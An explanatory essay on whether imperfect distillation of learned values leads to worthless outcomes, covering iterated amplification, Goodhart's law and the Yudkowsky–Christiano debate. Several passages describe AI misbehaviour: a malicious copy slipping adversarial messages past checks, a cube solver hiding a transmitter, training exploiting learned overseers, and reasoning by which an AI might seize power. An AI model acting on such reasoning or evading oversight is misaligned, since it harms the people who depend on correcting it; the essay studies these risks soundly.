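# Fragility of value and the errors that distillation introduces

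## Distillation, learned objectives and optimization pressure

Distillation trains one machine learning model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large, slow or expensive to run, and the student is smaller and faster. The copy is never exact, and developers accept some errors in exchange for speed. For most products these errors are an engineering matter, but they become a question for AI safety when the teacher's behaviour includes judgements about what is good for people and a powerful system acts on the student's version of those judgements.

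In an ordinary case of distillation, a company has a large language model that is good at mathematics. Its engineers give the model many thousands of problems, save the worked answers, and train a small model to predict those answers piece by piece. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has released several small models trained this way, with its large reasoning model R1 as the teacher, as Guo, Yang and colleagues report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

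The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. Their students learned from the teacher's whole spread of probabilities as well as from its top answer. An image model looking at a BMW might give "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, and the ratio between them carries information about how the teacher generalizes. For language models, Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training pushes down as

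loss(c) = −Σₐ q(a | c) · log π(a | c)

where c is the text so far, a runs over the possible next tokens (words or parts of words), q is the teacher's probability and π the student's. The loss is lowest when π equals q. Training lowers the average of this loss over whatever texts the engineers collected, so a disagreement on a text that hardly ever comes up costs the student almost nothing.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

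The teacher need not be a single model. Amplification means making a stronger system by letting a person or a model work with many copies of a current model and more time. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed alternating the two operations to train AI on tasks too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, describes it with a personal assistant as the example:

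1. A person, H, trains a first model, A0, to do an assistant's work roughly as H would do it.
2. H works with many copies of A0. One copy looks for a meeting time, another plans lunch, another balances a budget, and H combines the results. The combined system makes better decisions than A0 alone, but it is slow and costly, because each decision takes many calls to A0 and some of H's time.
3. Engineers train a new model, A1, to reproduce the combined system's decisions directly and quickly.
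4. H works with copies of A1, engineers train A2 on the results, and the loop repeats.

In symbols, A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(n))). The precedent is the Go program AlphaGo Zero, in which a tree search calls a neural network many times to find better moves than the network would pick alone, and training then teaches the network to predict the moves the search selected. Go has an external standard, which is winning the game. Christiano and colleagues point out that their loop has no external standard and that its objective is implicit in how H splits up questions and combines the answers. Any objective the final model has must therefore come through distillation.

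Step 3 doesn't specify how A1 learns from the combined system. A1 can imitate the system, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls imitative amplification, or engineers can extract a reward function (a rule that scores behaviour) from the system and train A1 to maximize it. In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained their model to predict the combined system's answers, but they suspected that many important applications would use a learned reward.

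Those experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph of 64 vertices, with a hand-written program standing in for H. The loop learned the tasks almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break a question down, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. This is decent evidence that the loop can be stable, but it is no evidence about whether the loop preserves values, because every question had a checkable answer and the program had no values.

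According to Cotra's summary, real use requires the distillation step to produce a fast model that behaves as its overseer would have, without "losing important aspects of what H values". *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* mostly criticizes amplification. It treats the success of distillation as an empirical question, remarking only that the step may introduce small noise and error. Any such error can spread, because A1 becomes a component of the system that teaches A2.

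### Why the copy is inexact

A student model learns from a finite set of examples and has to extrapolate to other cases, so two students can agree on every training example and still differ elsewhere.

The student's capacity is also limited, and Hinton and colleagues observed that a small model typically "cannot exactly match" the teacher's probabilities. A better teacher does not necessarily help. Song and Zheng describe a scaling study by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which, for a student of fixed size and training budget, improving the teacher first improved the student and then made it worse. The study measured how well students predicted held-out text, not how closely they matched their teachers. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related finding that small reasoning models trained on long chains of reasoning from strong teachers did worse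 than those trained by simpler methods.

Training itself is another source of error. It stops short of the best student that the data and the capacity would allow, and it often takes place in situations unlike those the student will face. A language model writes one token at a time and continues from what it has already written. If its training texts all came from the teacher, it has had no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) uses the standard name for this mismatch, exposure bias.

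A classic result on imitation by Ross and colleagues (2011), which Song and Zheng cite, bounds the damage in the worst case. Suppose a task has T steps and the student slips with probability ε at each step while it is still on the teacher's path. A slip at the first step can spoil all T steps, a slip at the second can spoil T − 1, and so on, so the expected number of spoiled steps can reach about ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or roughly εT²/2. This worst case grows with the square of the task's length, so if the student slips once in 10,000 steps, a 100-step task loses at most about half a step on average, and a 1,000-step task can lose about 50.

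That bound assumes that the student never recovers from an error, but many students do. Engineers can also use on-policy distillation, in which the teacher gives feedback on the student's own attempts. This helps most when the teacher can recover from a bad start, though Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance after the student makes an error.

### What "error" can mean

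People use the word for at least three different things, and the argument over distillation goes wrong quickly when they run together.

The student may simply do the task worse than its teacher. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 mistakes on a test of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 mistakes when it learned without a teacher and 74 when it was distilled from the large one. The seven mistakes it made beyond its teacher's 67 are a loss of skill. A planner with the same kind of loss would pursue its teacher's ends slightly less well.

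The student may also match the teacher nearly everywhere but act differently in rare cases. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the examples used for distillation. The student then made 206 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, an error rate of about 2%. Of those mistakes, 133 fell on the 1,010 threes, so it misread about 13% of the threes and under 1% of everything else. Raising one number, the network's bias towards answering "3", cut the total to 109 mistakes, with only 14 on threes. The student had picked up most of what it needed about threes from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. However, the researchers knew which digit was missing, and they chose the correction by looking at the test results.

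The remaining possibility, and the only one that is directly an error in values, is that the student works towards different outcomes from the ones its teacher would choose. This may happen even if the student plans as well as its teacher and behaves the same way in every test.

A rare-case error can act like a preference, however. The digit reader has no preference against threes, but someone who wanted misread digits would feed it threes. Rarity gives little protection once a person or an automatic process searches for inputs that a model gets wrong. An evaluator that overrates one strange kind of plan will steer a planner towards that kind of plan, even if nobody would say the evaluator wants it.

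### True value, learned objective and the pressure between them

Let U, the true value, be the function that scores outcomes as the people concerned would score them on reflection. Let V, the learned objective or proxy, be the scoring of outcomes that a trained system in fact pursues, or the score its developers use to train it or to select among its outputs. These symbols are an idealization, but the argument is hard to state without them. Nobody can write U down, and *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* objects that human preferences are "underdefined, contradictory, and manipulable", in which case there may be no single U to copy. It is also an open question whether a given network pursues anything as tidy as a V. Even a perfect copy can be bad, because if the teacher's own objective departs from U, a student that copies it faithfully will depart from U in the same way.

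There are two common ways to measure how close U and V are. The average-case error is the typical size of |U(x) − V(x)| over the outcomes x that ordinarily come up. The worst-case error is the largest size of this difference for any x. Training on samples mainly reduces the average-case error, and testing on samples mainly measures it.

Which measure matters depends on optimization pressure, meaning how strongly a process selects for high scores. The standard example is best-of-N selection, which generates N candidates, scores each with V and keeps the one with the highest score. There is no pressure when N = 1, and the pressure increases with N.

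Suppose the true values U of candidates are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and V equals U for all but one candidate in a thousand. Those exceptions are worthless (U = 0), and V assigns them 11. The average-case error is then 0.011, which most engineers would consider good, but the worst-case error is 11.

| Candidates compared (N) | Chance that a worthless candidate wins | Average true value of the winner |
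|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | about 0 |

V is the same function in every row, but moderate selection on it works very well and heavy selection is disastrous. The example was set up to produce this result, since V's errors are all overestimates at the very top of the scale, and the process that generates candidates does produce the overrated ones. If V had *underrated* the same proportion of good candidates, the search would have passed over them and lost very little.

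The general pattern is Goodhart's law, which Christiano and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Their example is user satisfaction ratings, which may track long-term benefit to society reasonably well while nobody is trying to raise them. A system that maximizes the ratings may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high marks. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* similarly argues that the optimum of an "almost" right proxy could still be disastrous by people's true values.

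Reinforcement learning applies this pressure during training by repeatedly adjusting a model towards outputs that score well, and developers already take precautions against it. When Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1, they scored mathematics and code with fixed rules, such as whether the final answer was correct, because they had found that models exploit neural networks used as scorers in large-scale training. They had no such rule for general helpfulness and used a learned score, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage. They found that more steps with this score could lead the model to exploit it.

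### The question and the positions on it

Suppose a student, or the last in a long chain of students, ends up with a V that is very close to U on everything its developers checked. Suppose a powerful system then optimizes V hard, across far more possibilities than anyone checked. Is the result nearly as good as if the system had optimized U, or close to worthless?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, holds that human value is fragile, so that extreme optimization of slightly wrong values leads to outcomes that are nearly worthless by the right ones. In a 2018 exchange with Paul Christiano, he raised the related worry that distillation could copy a system imperfectly and lose whatever made the original safe. One reply is that neural networks learn human concepts closely enough for the remaining gap to be harmless. Another grants that the gap may be real but holds that a nearly correct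 objective is tolerable anyway, for instance in a corrigible system, meaning one that accepts correction, retraining and shutdown even while its values are imperfect. A person can accept either reply without the other.

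## The case that slightly wrong values lead to worthless outcomes

Yudkowsky set out the fragility view in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morals and metamorals reliably and in detail. By metamorals he means, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals. He would welcome a future very different from the present, such as a galaxy of strange beings with incomprehensible pursuits, but he thinks it would come about only if something that valued variety and strangeness steered towards it.

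### Losing one value at a time

Yudkowsky argues by imagining minds that share all but one part of human value. His best-known example is a mind without boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It would find the best experience available and replay it until the end of time.

Suppose there is room for a million experiences. The best possible one is worth 100, and 999,999 other good ones are worth 90 each. The mind's objective, V, adds up the worth of the experiences and has no term for repetition. A million copies of the best experience score 100 million and a million different experiences score about 90 million, so the mind chooses the copies. People who value variety might count the best experience once and give the repeats no value. By their values, U, the copies are worth 100 in total and the varied future is worth about 90 million. V and U agree exactly on the worth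 of each single experience, so a test that checked experiences one at a time would find no error.

The same V would do little harm in a weaker mind that could only choose among ordinary human lives, because every option would contain plenty of variety.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a mind values the feelings that people enjoy but not the facts that those feelings are about. It feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends, but it has done neither. He also imagines machines that make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he says he doesn't know whether this is possible. In a companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. He thinks there is more than one value whose loss alone would make the future worthless, though he allows that this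 isn't true of every value.

These cases support the claim that some complete omissions are ruinous, but they don't show that small errors in general are. In his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes Katja Grace's point that the cases involve quite specific sorts of slight difference. He also quotes Yudkowsky's broader claim that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value that an AI created from it would fall rapidly.

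A more recent essay from the research organisation Forethought, *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), treats the value of the future as a product of many factors. With ten factors, each at 90% of its best level, the product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of the maximum. If any factor is zero, the product is zero. But a future that falls radically short of what is possible isn't necessarily worthless. MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, that such a future could still be wonderful by present standards.

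### How the proxy and the goal come apart

The usual explanation for why an error that looks small would decide the outcome is extremal Goodhart, one of four forms of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). The measure and the goal agree over a familiar range, but optimization pushes past that range, where they may no longer agree.

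Suppose a gardener has tried giving a plant between 0 and 2 litres of water a week. The true yield from w litres is U = 10w − w², and the gardener fits the straight line V = 8w, which is never wrong by more than 1 over that range. V increases with w, so maximizing it means pouring the whole can each week. With a 3-litre can, the yield is 21, which is higher than any the gardener has recorded. With a 5-litre can, it is 25, the highest possible. With a 10-litre can, the yield is 0, although V predicts 80.

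Carlsmith states the general argument loosely, as the closest thing he has seen to a formal case for fragility. It can be broken into steps:

1. V is close enough to U that the two are correlated within a restricted range of outcomes.
2. A weak optimizer searches mostly within that range, so a high V is good evidence of a high U.
3. A strong optimizer searches much harder over a much larger space, and the highest V in that space lies outside the range.
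4. Out there the correlation breaks down. A maximal V then carries no information about U, and the expected U is the average for a random point in the space.
5. A random arrangement of matter and energy is worth almost nothing to people, so the expected result is worth almost nothing.

The argument depends most on step 4, which has the least support. A correlation may weaken outside the familiar range without vanishing. Carlsmith himself says the argument isn't airtight and needs a fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks.

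*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes two ways it can break. First, the model behind V may leave out factors that dominate after optimization. For example, a formula for a car's fuel use fitted at town speeds might ignore air resistance, which matters far more on a motorway. Second, optimization may create conditions under which the system behaves differently, as with the gardener's plant, where only heavy watering waterlogs the soil.

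*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, contrasts extremal Goodhart with regressional Goodhart, in which V is roughly U plus random noise. In the regressional case, V usually overstates U for the candidate with the highest V, and a Bayesian correction can allow for that. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply, often with little or no warning. In the gardener's case, for example, the first step beyond the tested range improved the yield.

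The argument therefore holds even if no one could have seen the error beforehand. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, a small error on tested examples doesn't limit how large the error can be on the policies that optimization reaches.

### A theorem about omitted attributes

For one kind of error there is a proof. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who relies on a robot to improve the world but can describe only part of what she wants. The model has four parts:

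- A state of the world is a list of L attributes that the person cares about. Her true value U rises with each of them.
- Resources are limited. Every attribute uses some, and each has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy V rises with each of the attributes it mentions, but it mentions fewer than L of them.
- The robot keeps raising V until it is as high as the limit on resources allows. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

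Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. The proof is that if an unmentioned attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly without lowering V and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that V does mention. This would raise V, so the robot would not yet have reached a final state.

Their example is a content recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. U is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in V, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero. The last column of the table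 shows what changes if U is the product of the four attributes instead of their sum.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | V | U as a sum | U as a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 49 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 625 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 49 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0 |

V rises all the way down the table, while U rises to its best possible level and then falls below where it started. The designer ends up with 71% of the best achievable value if the attributes add, which is disappointing but not catastrophic, and with none of it if they multiply. The theorem shows that maximizing V drives the omitted attributes to their minimum in both cases, and the damage varies with how much U depends on them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this first result may not even be a bad outcome.

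Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For any level of true value, however low, optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually push U to that level or below, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor and that the feasible states above each level of U form a compact set. Compactness means, loosely, that if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. Compactness is also necessary, because without it the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

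Diminishing returns are enough to meet the condition in simple cases. Take two attributes, x and y, with x + y ≤ 0 and

U = −e^(−x) − e^(−y)

so that more of something plentiful adds little and growing scarcity hurts more and more. The best state is x = y = 0, where U = −2. A robot that sees only x pushes y to its floor. If the floor is −1, U ends at about −3. It ends at about −148 if the floor is −5, and at about −22,000 if the floor is −10.

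The argument from resources supports fragility better than the argument about random points, because it doesn't require the optimum to be random. A world that is decent for people uses resources, and an agent whose goal gives people no weight has other uses for them. The result holds whichever attributes the designer picks and whatever algorithm the robot runs.

The theorem's assumptions are strong, however. V must give the omitted attribute no weight, so the theorem doesn't cover a proxy that gives it too little weight. (Where V leaves nothing out, the result depends on the tail of the gap between V and U, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024).) Every attribute must also compete for resources. If revenue could rise only in a healthy community, optimizing revenue would protect the community's well-being.

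Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also use the model to find ways to avoid the loss. If the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute at its current level, a suitable proxy makes every gain in V a gain in U. The person can also replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that currently matter most to her per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement for a while, as long as the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly relative to how fast she reacts, and leaves her able to change the proxy. The unlimited loss occurs when the robot endlessly optimizes an incomplete objective that nobody revises.

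### What fragility claims and what it leaves open

Fragility describes how much the value of the outcome changes when the objective changes slightly and everything else stays the same. The size of that change depends heavily on those other conditions. The same flawed V may be tolerable in a system that stops at a good enough result and ruinous in a maximizer that nobody can stop. People who agree on how far V is from U can still disagree about fragility because one of them pictures a single unstoppable maximizer and another pictures many systems that people keep correcting.

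As Carlsmith words the claim, extreme optimization for slightly wrong values tends to lead to "valueless/horrible places". This leaves open whether real systems will optimize that hard. A trained system might have many goals, some easy to satisfy, or it might follow rules about how to act that are not goals for the outcome. It isn't obvious that such a system would maximize any one score.

Fragility also doesn't determine how values change under reflection, because it concerns the values that agents finally optimize for. Two agents with slightly different convictions might reach the same values after long reflection, in which case fragility would not lead them to different outcomes, or the small initial differences between them might grow instead.

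Some values are not fragile. If U requires only that at least one paperclip exist, a paperclip maximizer satisfies it completely. A person whose only concern is to prevent suffering loses little in a universe of bare rock. And if V includes some real concern for what other people want, optimizing V may also satisfy much of U. The claim that slightly wrong values lead to worthless outcomes is therefore false in general, and is defensible only for values like ours, which require many things at once and whose pursuit would use all available resources.

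The usual argument that a powerful AI would take over the world doesn't depend on value being fragile. Suppose an AI would get 99% of what it wants in a world that people control. If taking over is very easy, the last 1% may be reason enough to do it. The same reasoning could apply to an AI with quite good values, unless those values include an objection to seizing power. Fragility matters for whether people would find any value in what the AI does after taking over.

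Fragility of value can also affect an AI's decision to attempt a takeover when the attempt is difficult and risky. If people are going to strongly optimize the future for values that differ slightly from the AI's, that future may be almost worthless by the AI's standards, in which case the AI has more to gain from taking the risk.

Even a badly flawed objective doesn't by itself show that a permanent disaster would follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires a further argument for how the flaw would lead to an irreversible outcome and why the remaining chances to preserve or restore what people value would not be enough.

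### Fragility between people

None of the five steps above is specific to machines. Carlsmith argues in *An even deeper atheism* that if a slight difference in values is ruinous under extreme optimization, the slight differences between people's values should be ruinous too.

Yudkowsky's examples divide people. Carlsmith has friends who would accept repeating an optimal experience forever, or a life of optimal experiences with no contact with reality. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* objected that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and wondered whether the essay described human boredom or only Yudkowsky's. If such preferences survive reflection, these people's values differ from Yudkowsky's in the same way a paperclip maximizer's do.

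Carlsmith also borrows an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which moral systems are like train lines that share a stretch of track and then run in opposite directions. They all condemn stealing from the poor and approve of giving to charity. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about most ordinary cases. But with unlimited power, according to Carlsmith, classical utilitarians would aim for a universe of bliss and negative utilitarians for an empty one.

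A defender of fragility can reply that people would converge on similar values if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls robust convergence of this kind a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky explains that an AI's reflection might go astray because reality corrects false beliefs but not a wrong utility function, and this applies to human reflection as well. People do start much closer to each other than an AI may start to any of them, but the general argument includes no estimate of how close they must start to converge.

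Taken to its extreme, the argument implies that nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even a later version of themselves who has read a different book. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion. Carlsmith expects that a great many people would create a future much better than one full of paperclips.

If he is right, the most general form of the argument for fragility proves too much, and something must limit how far slightly different values can diverge. That is some evidence against the view that any departure from U is fatal. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a network's values might differ from a person's by much more than two people's values differ. Still, the question becomes whether a network's values fall within whatever range makes other people's values tolerable, rather than whether they match ours exactly.

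### Competition among many agents

One of the earliest objections is that competition would prevent the worst outcomes. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky anticipates the argument that boredom evolved because it was useful, so minds without it would lose out to minds that have it.

His answer, from *In Praise of Boredom*, is to separate exploration from the enjoyment of novelty. Any efficient agent has to explore, because it might find a better way to get what it wants. A paperclip maximizer would do a lot of research at first, but as discoveries became less valuable, it would spend more of its time using the best method it had found. Humans want a steady supply of new things for its own sake. Competition would reward useful exploration, but there is no obvious reason it would preserve the enjoyment of novelty.

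This answer works best for a mind that has run out of important things to learn. Critics of the essay have replied that a mind with rivals must always keep learning, because its rivals keep changing the environment. They also argue that no agent can relentlessly optimize a single function unless it first gains an overwhelming advantage over all the others.

The reply is partly convincing, because it removes the conditions under which fragility is most plausible. But it holds only if the competition lasts. One agent might win, or the survivors might agree to divide up the resources and each optimize its own share. If one survivor then made only paperclips and another only staples, the result would be no better for people than a universe of paperclips alone.

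Permanent competition wouldn't be enough either. It may keep agents curious, but Yudkowsky's list also includes sympathy and consciousness, and it is unclear whether either helps an agent win. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if great futures are a narrow target, the future is unlikely to turn out mostly great, meaning at least half as good as the best feasible future, without anyone aiming at what is good overall.

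In a world of many agents, people would do better if they kept a share of the power and resources themselves. The future would then contain some of what they value because they would still be working towards it, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's thesis. Competition among copies of one distilled student would protect them much less, since every copy would have the same errors in its V.

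## The case that imperfect copying loses alignment

In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of Christiano's plan to build powerful AI by repeated amplification and distillation. MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, published it as *Challenges to Christiano's Capability Amplification Proposal*, with Christiano's replies interspersed. Much of it is about amplification, particularly whether a crowd of small agents can safely handle ideas that none of them understands. On copying, the two men agree that an exact imitation of a good person would behave as that person would, and so would have the same alignment, meaning roughly that it would act on good values and try to do what people want.

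No real copy is exact. Yudkowsky asked how fast alignment disappears as the imitation gets worse, and he didn't claim to know. He raised the question because he had objected earlier that perfect imitation would require a lot of resources, and Christiano's answers suggested that Christiano didn't plan to use it.

### The X-and-only-X problem

Exact imitation would be valuable because it avoids what Yudkowsky calls the X-and-only-X problem. Suppose developers want an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube in few moves (X). They can easily score any program it writes by running it, checking whether the cube is solved and counting the moves, and they can train the AI against that score. But if the AI writes a program that does X and also secretly manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals (Y), that program scores just as well as one that does only X.

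The developers want a program that the AI optimized only for X. Whether they have one depends on how the AI arrived at the program, and they can't learn that by watching the program solve cubes. They could add a test for phone signals if they had thought of them, but there are any number of other Ys. A careful team therefore has to do new research that a careless team would skip by just training on X. Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that difficulties of this kind would together add two years to a project.

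A well-meaning person who writes a cube solver doesn't put a transmitter in it, and neither does an exact copy of that person, so nobody has to list every unwanted thing the program might also do.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem, but he doesn't think it is plausible. Yudkowsky argues against it on the grounds that copying is harder than outperforming. It is easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shusaku than one whose play a scholar couldn't tell from his. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could copy a person exactly would need all of that person's abilities as well as its own, and Yudkowsky concludes that it would be a superintelligence. Its developers would have to trust it before they had a safe copy to help them. If they use a weaker AI to avoid this danger, they get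 a worse copy and need to know how much alignment it keeps.

### Three ways for a copy to be inexact

Yudkowsky's answer depends on the sense in which the copy is near the original.

Even if the copy's outputs are a small numerical distance from the person's, he expects the guarantee against hidden Ys to fail very quickly if something clever chooses where the differences fall. Later in the critique, he gives an example in which an organization of copies passes around a quadrillion (10¹⁵) messages on the way to an answer. For a billion (10⁹) of those messages, a malicious copy has a one-in-a-million chance of substituting a message chosen to do harm. The average-case error is extraordinarily low, at 10⁻¹² substitutions per message, but the organization still receives about a thousand messages written by an adversary.

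It would take a very long time to show that the copy is unfaithful by comparing it with a real person. The copy only has to lower the probability of each genuine message by one part in a million to make room for its substitutes, so each comparison is very weak evidence against it. After n comparisons, the odds that the copy is faithful have fallen by a factor of about e^(n/1,000,000). A thousandfold drop takes about seven million comparisons, each of which requires a day of somebody's thinking in the scheme as Yudkowsky understood it. Christiano guessed that better mathematics could reduce this to a small fixed number of comparisons per bad copy. But he had already become pessimistic about the method this mathematics was meant for, which trains many predictors and checks them against one another.

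The example depends on an adversary. A thousand randomly garbled messages in a quadrillion would probably do little harm, because the recipients could ask again. The substitutions are dangerous because the adversary chooses which messages to replace and what to replace them with. Small output errors therefore support Yudkowsky's conclusion only if training produces a copy with goals of its own, or if some later search finds the copy's weak points.

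Alternatively, the copy might behave exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower. Yudkowsky thinks the guarantee would then be pretty good, as long as the developers know for certain that nothing else differs. This copy might write a slower cube solver, but it wouldn't hide a transmitter in it. Yet its outputs could differ from Christiano's much more than the malicious copy's do, since someone who thinks a little less well may word almost every message differently. Training that only penalizes differences in output therefore doesn't ensure that the remaining errors will be harmless.

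Finally, the copy might be so good that no human judge could tell it from a person. Yudkowsky thinks the guarantee is then gone entirely. The judge can rule out any Y that people would notice but not the others, which Yudkowsky thinks include a great many lethal ones. For the same reason, he doesn't think people can make an untrusted superintelligence safe by checking its outputs for bad consequences.

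### What Christiano relies on instead

Christiano wants copies to stay aligned even if they are much less competent than the original, and he expects them to "mess up all over the place". In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, not from imperfect copying alone. He would therefore start with weak agents that aren't optimizing for anything harmful, combine them in a way that adds no harmful optimization, and repeat.

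This assumes that incompetence and misalignment can be kept apart, but Christiano has acknowledged that in some designs they can't. If a system predicts a person's preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction, even a small error in the prediction makes the search work against the person. This is the fragility argument, and he accepts it for that design. He proposes training for corrigible behaviour instead of optimal behaviour. He hoped this would separate incompetence from misalignment more sharply, though he called this hope highly speculative at the time.

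Christiano also wants a stronger system to inspect each copy. When engineers train A(n+1), the amplified system that teaches it also oversees it. This overseer would examine the copy's internal workings as well as its answers, for instance by sharing parts of the copy's neural network. In the Rubik's Cube case, any knowledge the copy used to design the transmitter would ideally be available to the overseer too. Christiano calls this informed oversight.

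The overseer has to be aligned itself, which requires every earlier round to have gone well. It also has to withstand the training process. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that when a learned overseer provides the feedback, exploiting the overseer is part of what training rewards. An ordinary training algorithm can be the adversary, even without a scheming AI, because it will find the overseer's mistakes if they lead to higher scores.

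Christiano called informed oversight and reliable worst-case behaviour hard problems, but saw no reason to be very pessimistic about them. He told Yudkowsky that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his own approach was doomed.

### Copies of copies

Yudkowsky writes D for the degree of imperfection a scheme allows, and calls a copy of a person a D-imitation if it is imperfect to that degree. If engineers combine many D-imitations into a larger system and then train an equally imperfect copy of that system, they get a DD-imitation. Christiano's loop consists of such copies from the second round on.

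Yudkowsky listed what he would have to believe before taking a practical interest in the scheme. D-imitations and DD-imitations would both have to preserve the goodness of the people they copy. Combined, they would have to form a system powerful enough to matter, whose behavior still reflected the goodness of its parts. There would have to be some way to trust the AIs that do the copying without first having an aligned superintelligence. The slowdown relative to rival projects would also have to be closer to 20 times than to a million. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal.

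Whether errors add up, cancel or grow depends on what each round does with the errors it inherits. As a simple model, let d(n) be the distance between the nth copy's values and the original person's. Suppose each round multiplies the inherited error by r and adds a fresh error e:

d(n+1) = r · d(n) + e

With no initial error and r = 1, the total error after 20 rounds is 20e. If the fresh errors point in random directions, they partly cancel and the total is typically about 4.5e. With r = 0.5, each round removes half of the existing error, and the total never exceeds 2e. With r = 1.2, the total after 20 rounds is about 187e. Neither man had evidence about which case is realistic for values. Christiano hopes that a corrigible system would help people find and fix its errors, which would keep r below 1.

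Occasional outright failures can build up faster than gradual drift. Christiano observed in 2016 that naive amplification makes a system less reliable, because the failure of any part can make the whole fail. Failures would compound, for example, if training gave each new copy a 0.1% chance of failure, each amplified system relied on ten decisions by the previous copy, and a single bad decision spoiled the result that the next copy learns. Christiano suggested having three copies discuss each decision and vote, so that two good copies can overrule a bad one.

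| Round | Chance of failure without voting | Chance of failure with three-way voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.103% |
| 3 | 10.5% | 0.103% |
| 4 | 67% | 0.103% |

The last column assumes that the three copies fail independently. Copies of the same student are likely to fail on the same inputs, and voting can't correct a failure that all three share. Voting can even increase errors. When each copy gets a question wrong 70% of the time, a majority of three independent copies gets it wrong 78% of the time. Voting also requires the good copies to recognize a bad proposal, and Christiano noted that a bad copy much cleverer than the other two would probably sway the outcome.

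Failures therefore look manageable over many rounds only if they are random rather than shared. Distillation gives some reason to expect shared failures, because each round trains one student and then runs many copies of it.

### Why the loop worked for Go

Christiano offered the AlphaGo programs, which became superhuman at Go, as a model for his loop. Yudkowsky replied that Go has an exact win condition. The network may misjudge a position during the search, but the rules determine who won each game the program plays against itself, and copying the network can't change them. In the simple model above, the win condition would keep r below 1.

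To show what happens without one, he imagined a different Go program, a recurrent network that finds slightly better moves the longer it runs. An engineer trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first one reaches after 100 steps, runs it for another 200 steps from there, trains another network to jump to the resulting state, and so on. The final program can only approach whatever moves the original network would settle on if it ran forever. Those moves may be bad, even though the original played to win, and the process would not reveal this because it never checks who wins.

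We have no rules for scoring an outcome by human values, as we do for the final position in a game, so amplification has to build its training signal from scratch, as Christiano and Amodei explain in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018).

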